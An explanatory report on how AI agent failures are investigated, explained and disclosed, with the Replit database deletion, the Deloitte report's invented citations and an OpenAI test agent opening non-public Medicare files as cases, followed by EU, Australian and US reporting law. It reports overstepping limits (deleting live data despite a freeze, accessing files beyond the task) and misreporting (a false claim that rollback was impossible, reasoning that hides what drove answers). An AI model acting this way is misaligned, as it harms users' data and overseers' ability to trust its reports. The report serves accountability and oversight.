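A simpler method is to ask the agent what it did wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from a user's description. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing without his permission. But it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

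The freeze Lemkin relied on was only an instruction in a conversation, and no permission setting enforced it. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after a database query returned no results. It also wrote that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but the function worked when Lemkin tried it.

Lemkin told the story on X as it happened. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said that Replit had backups and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which probably explains the false statement about rollback. Replit also began to separate the databases that agents use for development from those that hold live data, and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. The missing separation explains the loss better than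 panic does, because it was something the company could fix.

The agent made three claims that need different checks: that it had deleted the data, that the data could not be recovered, and that it had panicked. The database log could confirm the deletion. Trying the rollback function showed that the data could be recovered. No record could confirm the panic, and nobody has shown that this human emotion played any part. An owner who believed the agent about recovery might have rebuilt the database by hand or, worse, told clients that their data was permanently lost.

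### Whether written reasoning reflects what determined the answer

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can also leave out what influenced the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

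In another experiment that year, Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the correct answer, 95, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That explanation did not describe what had happened in the network.

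*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. An agent reviewing its own run may therefore overlook an error that it would catch in someone else's. A separate model, or the same model shown the trace as someone else's work, would probably be a better reviewer.

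Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in models that examine other agents' failures. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to recognise the decisive step. Qwen 7B, a small open model, found the step in 14.3% of short runs with the best prompt, while the probe found it in 47.6%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the decisive step and those that produced its answer. This raised the model's own score to 30.2% on short runs, but it reached only 10.7% on long ones.

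They interpret the result as showing that the model has information it does not express. Some of the gap may instead exist because the probe had learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had not. The probe may have learned patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the decisive step tends to come. The later intervention makes their interpretation more plausible, but it also relied on labelled examples to choose which parts of the model to connect.

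Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its text may omit what decided the answer. On a long task, it often has to write down intermediate results to use them later, and those passages are more likely to have affected what it did. If an agent's reasoning before a deletion includes the sentence "this is only the test database", that gives an investigator a good reason to check what information the agent had about the database. If the reasoning does not mention a suspicious document, that is only weak evidence that the document had no influence.

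### What a client can be told

A company hardly needs an automated tool to find the failed step for a single client who has lost money. The engineers who labelled runs for In and colleagues each took about 31 minutes on a long run, so two people could read the trace independently in about an hour of combined work, then compare their conclusions. A tool might still suggest where to look first, or a step that both of them had missed.

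The same double reading would take more than 2,000 hours for 2,000 affected runs. Instead, a tool could sort the runs by probable cause while people read a random sample to check how often it was right. If they agreed with the tool on 55 of 100 runs, its true rate of agreement would probably be between 45% and 65%. That is accurate enough to show which faults are common and which repair should come first, but not to tell an individual client why their run failed, because almost half of the explanations would be wrong.

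The wording of a notice should depend on what supports it:

| Statement to the client | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The assistant deleted your file at 10:42." | The log of the tool that carried out the deletion |
| "It had the correct table but left out one entry." | A person's comparison of that step's input and output |
| "This omission caused the wrong total." | A recalculation or repeated reruns with only the omission corrected |
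| "The assistant misunderstood your instructions." | Tests with different instructions; the agent's own explanation is not enough |
| "We cannot recover your data." | A failed attempt to recover it |

An attribution tool can help a company find the step behind the second statement, and a rerun can support the third. As proof, the company can enclose the table and the assistant's list with the notice, so the client can see which entry is missing. It should not present the tool's confidence or the agent's apology as proof.

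## Two Australian cases of late notice

Good evidence about a failure is of little use to people who hear of the failure months later. In August 2025, Australia's employment department learned from a journalist that a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte cited books that do not exist. In September 2026, Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned from an email that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on one of the agency's websites 12 weeks earlier.

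### False references in a report on welfare penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework is an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their payments. In December 2024 the department commissioned Deloitte to examine whether the system worked as intended, including whether its code matched the law. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives the price as A$439,000. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte found widespread problems with the framework, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

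On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of references that an academic had questioned. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence about them under freedom of information law. The list included:

- two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. Crawford confirmed that she had written neither and that neither exists.
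- a law journal article by Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist
- a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Deloitte had cited it to justify principles for the software's design, but according to the journalist it argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as CFO Dive notes. Storyboard18 credits Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney with identifying the errors. Anyone could have found the false references by looking them up, but apparently nobody at Deloitte or the department did so for seven weeks.

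Deloitte explained the errors on 2 September in a letter that the Department of Finance has since released. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, which was analysing the framework's code with a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own systems. Just before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case about Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme.

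Completing a citation means supplying facts, although Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks". A language model asked to fill in a missing title can easily produce a plausible one for a book that doesn't exist. The model did this here even though staff had also given it the complete list of sources.

Deloitte's account of its own checks changed. In the September letter, the firm said staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies but had missed some errors. Six weeks later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department. In that apology, now in the parliamentary record, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

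### What Deloitte told its client

Deloitte also wrote in the September letter that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte's staff had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. She said they had apologised immediately and described the errors as limited to poorly transcribed citations. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing. According to Rishniw, Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

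The newspaper had suspected AI from the start, so the department had reason to suspect it too. But according to Rishniw, Deloitte first confirmed the cause to a different department.

The cause mattered because it determined how much the client had to check. If someone transcribes a citation badly, the source still exists and the other citations are probably fine, but if a language model filled in the citations, the client has to check all of them and any other passage the model worked on. Deloitte's review then found errors that were not on the journalist's list, including some in the summary of the court case, so the early assurance that the problem was limited to citations was wrong.

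Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September. According to Region, the department published it on Friday 3 October, when much of the country was starting a long weekend, and more than a dozen errors had been removed. Deloitte told the department that it had corrected footnotes and references, revised a case summary, and edited the grammar and structure. It also sent the department a marked-up copy headed "Not for distribution", which showed revisions that the public could not see.

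The corrected report discloses the use of AI, but in a misleading place. According to Deloitte's list, the new text in the methodology covers the agreed tool for the technical work. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes this text, which refers to a GPT-4o tool chain licensed by the department. The list has no entry for the tools that completed the citations, so a reader who knew that AI had caused the errors could easily conclude that the department's tool was responsible.

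In February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced this version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with another corrected version. The department's web page for the report mentions "identified corrections" but doesn't describe them.

Rishniw had asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, because the firm had not delivered a report of professional quality. Deloitte agreed to repay it.

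Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood, and the department's spokesperson also defended the substance of the review. This is plausible for the central part of the work, because comparing computer code with the law doesn't depend on journal articles. It is less convincing where Deloitte used academic work to support a recommendation, as it did with Carney's. Deloitte's own chief risk officer also directed the review that confirmed the findings. An outside check of which recommendations had relied on the false references would have been better evidence.

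### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare website

Services Australia was an affected third party that had not hired OpenAI and had no part in the test during which the agent opened its files. OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, describes an experimental model without the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI had asked the model about government spending on medicines, and it was supposed to answer from published statistics.

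Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following dates from documents tabled in Parliament. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: the agent opens non-public files. It was still 18 June in the United States, and most reports give that date.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the incident. It had been reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
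- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: the agency's security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: they confirm the weakness that OpenAI reported.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of the incident reaches Australia from New York.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from access to notice, but it uses the American date for one event and the Australian date for the other. Using the same country's dates for both gives 83 days.

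The government caused some of the delay after that. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

The choice of address is partly defensible, since security researchers normally use such inboxes to report weaknesses. But OpenAI was reporting what its own model had done, and it had better contacts. In early September, after the security team had recorded the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention it. Nobody has established whether Altman knew by then.

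In the five-paragraph email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, the company still said that the model had accessed no patient records, but it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency can quickly replace exposed credentials if it knows about them, but this first notice gave Services Australia no reason to do so.

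OpenAI apologised in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and said it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as calling the response "not good enough" and saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, closer monitoring during training, and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

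Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so it had not needed to give such notice.

### Detecting, understanding and telling

| | Deloitte report | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 July 2025 | 19 June 2026 |
| Company learns of it | 22 August, after 49 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
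| Company finds out what happened | AI confirmed as the cause by 2 September | Still reviewing on 28 September |
| Recipient learns of the failure | 22 August, from a journalist | 11 September, at least 30 days after OpenAI |
| Recipient learns that AI caused it | By 8 September | 11 September |
| Public learns of it | 22 August | 24 September |

Detection took longest in both cases. Even if OpenAI had written to Services Australia on the day it recorded the incident, the agency would have heard more than seven weeks late. Better monitoring of the tests would have saved more time than emailing the agency sooner. The agency's own monitoring did not detect the access either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

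ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". It had aimed to give the agencies a detailed account once the investigation was complete. But a company can notify agencies while it investigates, and the email the agency received after four weeks was short and gave a wrong assurance about credentials.

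Deloitte could have told its client without an investigation that it had used AI on the citations, because its staff knew this before delivery. According to Rishniw, they kept this from the department for more than two months. A sentence about it in the July report would have given the department a reason to check a few references before publishing. Disclosing AI use at delivery takes less work than any notice after a failure, and it can be done before anyone has noticed an error.

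The contract made a large difference once the problem was known. Rishniw could phone a named person at Deloitte at 1:24 p.m. and ask for an answer by the end of the day. She could also demand corrections in writing and ask for money back. Services Australia had no such contract with OpenAI, and their exchange began with an email to a public inbox. But the agency had the support of a government that could take the matter to Altman and question the company in Parliament. A small business whose files an agent had opened would have had neither a contract nor that support.

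The contract did not help other people affected by Deloitte's report. The report, published by the government, credited Crawford with two books that did not exist, and jobseekers had an interest in whether the review of their penalties was sound. Crawford and the jobseekers depended on an academic who checked the references and a newspaper that published the result.

### Telling early or waiting for the facts

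People who are told early about a failure can protect themselves. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, the first working day after its staff read the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could probably have started about four weeks sooner, even without knowing why the model had behaved as it did. The recipient may also hold evidence the company lacks, such as server logs, and can lose it if notice comes late.

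Companies have reasonable arguments for waiting. Many suspicions prove unfounded, and a company that searches billions of runs will have many. OpenAI's review also covered activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where attempts to get past access controls failed and the downloaded material seems to have been public already. If companies sent an urgent message about every such finding, agencies might stop reading the messages carefully.

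A simple calculation shows how sure a company should be before it writes. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, L the loss that early notice would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm to the recipient. Early notice is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

p > C / (L + C)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs an agency A$20,000 in staff time and early notice of a real incident saves it A$480,000. The company should write to the agency as soon as the probability that the incident is real exceeds 20,000 / 500,000, or 4%. If early notice would save only A$20,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Once a security team has recorded an incident at a named agency, the probability is likely to be above both thresholds.

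The company making the decision bears little of L or C, but it does bear the embarrassment and the legal risk. Both give it reason to wait, whether or not waiting is best for the recipient.

A second argument for waiting is that early statements are often wrong. Deloitte's quick assurance about badly transcribed citations, for example, could have led the department to check too little. But OpenAI waited four weeks and still got the credentials wrong. In both cases the harmful part was an assurance about the limits of the problem. An early notice can omit that assurance or say that the limits are still unknown, and a later notice can add the cause, as in the two-stage letters suggested for the financial adviser's clients.

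Waiting makes more sense for public announcements. The tabled documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready. But as in the financial adviser's case, security is no reason to delay a private message to those affected.

Australia may soon give companies less choice about whether and when to report AI incidents. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this does not yet create a duty or set a start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly",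 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report in time are likely to get some protection from penalties, which would weaken the legal reason for waiting.

The effect of a three-day deadline will depend largely on when the reporting period starts. If it started only once a company had confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have spent the same four weeks validating them and still met the deadline. If it started when staff first recorded a credible suspicion, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August.

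## European Union law on records, incident reports, notice and evidence

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. Time spent validating the facts does not extend the limit. A similar rule in Australia would have given OpenAI until 27 August to report, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to a regulator, because the European rule does not require a provider to tell the affected organisation.

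A client has to look at several laws together. The AI Act covers records and reports to authorities. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to tell their clients about some failures, and the new Product Liability Directive helps injured people get evidence in court.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties described here apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding on public benefits. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

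Coding agents such as Cursor, Kiro and Claude Code and assistants that recommend investments would normally be outside these categories. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws. The Arkansas algorithm that set home care hours is a much clearer example of a high-risk use, because it determined how much public help people received.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Time limit |
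|---|---|---|
| 15 | The provider must build a system that stays accurate, robust and secure | The whole life cycle |
| 12 and 19 | The provider must build in automatic logs and keep those under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control, and report serious incidents to the provider and then the authority | At least six months for logs; immediately for incidents |
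| 20 | The provider must correct a system that breaks the rules and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Immediately |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | The system's lifetime |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale | 2, 10 or 15 days |
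| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people affected, if they ask | None stated |

Article 15 makes Asilomar's phrase about the operational lifetime a legal requirement. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the provider must state that level and how it is measured in the instructions for use, so a deployer can test whether the system still reaches it after an update. The provider must also protect the system against errors and attacks, for example with backups, and limit the risk that a system that keeps learning will train on its own biased output.

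The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations, monitor the system and notice substantial modifications. For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain. A record of times and outputs might be enough to comply, even if it lacked the document versions and tool results that investigators need to reconstruct a failure. A deployer whose supplier hosts everything may control no logs. Data protection law can require a company to delete some logs earlier. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

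Article 20 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to tell customers about a fault. It applies when a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, so it does not cover a loss of quality that leaves the system compliant. The provider must inform the companies that distribute or use the system, but the article does not require those companies to tell their own clients.

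Sidhu and colleagues set out the Act's definition of a serious incident, which determines when the provider has to report to the authority. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health, with a limit of 10 days for a death
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with a limit of two days
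- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The limit is two days for widespread violations and 15 days for the remaining cases. The definition covers only harm that has happened, not near misses. Even if the Act applied to robotaxis, Waymo's 25 recorded violations around school buses would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt.

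A provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence, but it may also make a provider hesitate over an urgent repair. Sending the first report at once is the easiest way to avoid this conflict.

For most Annex III systems, Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone refused a loan can ask the bank what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right was designed to explain decisions, not failures, so the bank might satisfy it by answering that the credit score was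 decisive and that income and existing debts mattered most, without mentioning that a faulty update had lowered thousands of scores.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply.

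| Provisions | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 15, 19, 20 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72, 73 and 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed by name |

The last row leaves it unclear when the articles on monitoring, incident reports and explanations take effect. They are in the Act's ninth chapter, while the Omnibus postpones three sections of the third, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. A provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until that definition applies, and that the provider therefore has nothing to report. Clients would be unwise to count on these three articles before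 December 2027.

Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without the new duties until the design changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years under the old rules. The exemption is a practical way to spare products already in use, but it gives providers a reason to describe an update as minor or to put off a useful one.

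The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on incident reports by August 2025. It issued a draft with a reporting template that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and companies could comment until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but the Commission has apparently not published one yet. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with an optional template for providers. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to prepare.

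The Omnibus strengthened investigations by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can now order such a company to preserve documents, give access to its system and explain how the system works. It can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. The company under investigation may see much of the AI Office's file, but the Omnibus gives no equivalent right to a client who complained. The client can read the published decision, which leaves out confidential information.

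### When a financial firm must tell its clients

About twenty kinds of financial firm have had to follow DORA since 17 January 2025, according to ActuIA's *The ECB Calls Its Banks on Mythos*. DORA covers information technology failures in general, so a firm doesn't have to decide whether AI was to blame before it reports one. For banks and payment firms, it also covers operational failures that affect payments, whether or not technology caused them.

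The main duties apply only to a "major" incident. Article 18 lists the criteria, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 turns them into thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service, which includes any service that requires a financial licence, and meets at least two of these conditions:

- Clients and transactions: it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the firm's financial counterparts, or more than 10% of the usual daily number or value of transactions. It also counts if it affects a client or counterpart that the firm has identified as especially relevant.
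- Reputation: it attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, for example.
- Duration: it lasts more than 24 hours, or interrupts a service that supports a critical function for more than two hours.
- Geography: it has effects in at least two member states.
- Data: the firm loses access to data, or can no longer trust or protect it, and this harms its business or its ability to meet legal requirements.
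- Cost: it costs the firm more than €100,000.

Malicious access to a critical service counts as a major incident if it may lead to data losses, with no second condition required. Most firms must also assess smaller incidents together if they happen at least twice in six months and appear to have the same root cause. This rule suits AI systems well because they can make the same small mistake many times.

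The firm sends its supervisor an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm takes longer than a day to classify the incident, it has four hours from classification to send the notification. Slow classification can therefore delay the first report, although the firm would have to justify the delay to a supervisor that can inspect its records. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final report, with the root cause, within a month of the intermediate one.

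Article 19 requires a firm to tell its clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests, and about what it has done to limit the harm. It must do so without undue delay as soon as it becomes aware of the incident. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws on AI incidents require a firm to notify its own clients. But Article 19 does not require the firm to tell clients the root cause, even after reporting it to the supervisor, and "without undue delay" is less definite than a number of hours.

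Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) summarises the first year of reports to supervisors. Financial firms across the EU reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. About two-thirds caused clients little or no disruption, which would leave more than 1,100 that clients probably noticed. The supervisory authorities see the limited disruption as a sign that firms often detected and contained problems in time. The reporting thresholds may also explain part of it, since an incident can cost €100,000 and affect offices in two countries without most clients noticing.

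Many failures begin outside the firm that has to report them. Wendelborn (2026) looks at how AI changes this risk in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB) published on 16 November. CNA's article on the study, *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), reports that about one-fifth of the incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with third-party providers, and that malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio explains that the data come from DORA reports of major incidents, and rightly warns that one-fifth is not the share of attacks that used AI. It is not the share of failures that AI caused either. The comparable figure for the whole financial sector in 2025 was almost one-third, but it covers more kinds of firm and counts failures at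 other financial firms as well as at technology suppliers.

A bank remains responsible for reporting an incident that began at a supplier, so it needs the supplier's help. Article 30 of DORA therefore requires their contract to oblige the supplier to assist during an incident, either free of charge or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also contain reporting duties and rights of inspection and audit. No comparable law protected PocketOS when it bought services from Cursor and Railway.

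### Evidence in court

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Free, open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, although a substantial update may bring an old system under the new rules.

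Under the traditional rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product was first sold. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software within the manufacturer's control, including faulty updates and missing safety updates. A court also considers the product's ability to learn after the sale when judging whether it was defective.

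The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be almost impossible when the manufacturer holds all the records. The directive helps in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and may require it in a form that is easy to understand.
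2. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, especially because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever is in doubt.

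The defendant can rebut each presumption. Suppose a household robot with AI software burns its owner the day after an update. The owner does not have to find the faulty step in the robot's program. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to hand over the update's test results, the court will presume that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer then has to show that it was safe.

The AI Act's short minimum retention period for logs weakens this protection. An injured person normally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable, but a provider may delete logs after six months. A defendant only has to disclose evidence "at its disposal", so it may argue that it has not withheld logs it deleted lawfully. An injured person should therefore ask the company in writing, as soon as possible, to preserve its logs.

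Only natural persons can claim under these rules. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for the defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, data used professionally, or purely financial loss. PocketOS and its rental companies would have had no claim, and neither would the clients of the financial adviser in the constructed case. A child injured by a defective robotaxi could claim, because third parties don't need a contract with the manufacturer. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service.

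Claims for other losses depend on contracts and national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence easier to obtain in claims based on a company's fault. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Member states must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. National laws may also differ on some points. For example, a state can, under certain conditions, hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A claimant has to check the law of the country concerned and when it took effect.

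### A bank's assistant sends payments to the wrong people

An invented case shows how the laws apply together. A bank with 400,000 clients in Belgium and the Netherlands offers an AI assistant that makes payments on request. The bank bought the assistant from a software company, which built it on another developer's model. On Monday 7 February 2028, an update makes the assistant confuse recipients with similar names and send 1,200 payments, totalling €900,000, to the wrong people. The bank notices at 9 a.m. and switches the assistant off.

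The failure affects 0.3% of the bank's clients, assuming one payment each. But it affects people in two countries, and the bank expects to spend €150,000 on extra work and refunds it cannot recover. The payment service also requires a licence, so the failure meets the conditions for a major incident. The bank classifies it as major at 1 p.m.

| From the bank to | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
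| Its financial supervisor | Initial notification | Monday, 5 p.m. |
| Its financial supervisor | Intermediate report | Thursday 10 February, 5 p.m., if it sent the first at 5 p.m. |
| Its financial supervisor | Final report, with the root cause | 10 March, if it sent the second on 10 February |
| Clients whose money is affected | The incident and the measures taken | Without undue delay |
| The data protection authority | The personal data that reached the wrong people, unless a risk to anyone is unlikely | Thursday 10 February, 9 a.m. |
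| The people whose data it was | The same breach, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |

The two notices about personal data come from the General Data Protection Regulation. Under EU payment law, if a client did not authorise a payment, the bank normally also has to refund it by the end of the next business day, in this case Tuesday. If the client authorised the payment but the bank carried it out wrongly, the bank must restore the account without undue delay and, on request, try to trace the money and tell the client the result. A client who spots a wrong payment should report it promptly, and within 13 months at most.

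The AI Act doesn't require an incident report, because a payment assistant is not on its list of high-risk uses. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the clients, because they have lost only money. They therefore depend on DORA and payment law, which deal less directly with AI and defective software.

If the update had also corrupted credit scores, the AI Act would apply to that part of the system, unless it was exempt as an older model. The bank would have to tell the software company immediately if it identified a serious incident, and the company would have up to 15 days to report it. It is less clear whether wrongly refused loans would count as a serious incident. That would depend mainly on whether the refusals broke rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Rejected applicants could ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86.

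Several important matters depend on contracts:

- Notice of updates. The bank needs to know about a change in advance, and to have time to test it. The software company needs the same promise from the model's developer.
- Notice of faults. DORA requires reporting duties in a contract for a critical function, but it leaves the number of hours to the parties. If the software company notices the fault on Sunday evening, a prompt call could prevent all 1,200 payments.
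- Records. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply to this assistant. The contract should list the logs that each company keeps, for how long, and who may see them.
- An explanation for clients. They have a right to know that the payments went wrong, but not that an update confused similar names.
- Further losses. A business client whose supplier stopped deliveries after a missed payment may want more than a refund.

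A large company may be able to negotiate the last two points with its bank, but consumers usually cannot.

### Incident reports in California and New York

American state laws also require reports to the government, but for a much smaller set of events. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable before any harm occurs, unlike a serious incident under the EU's definition.

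A developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition but generally allows 72 hours. Neither law would require anyone to report the bank's wrong payments or notify its clients. Both are meant to warn governments of disasters and leave ordinary operational failures to contracts and other laws.

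### Cost, overlap and weak rights for clients

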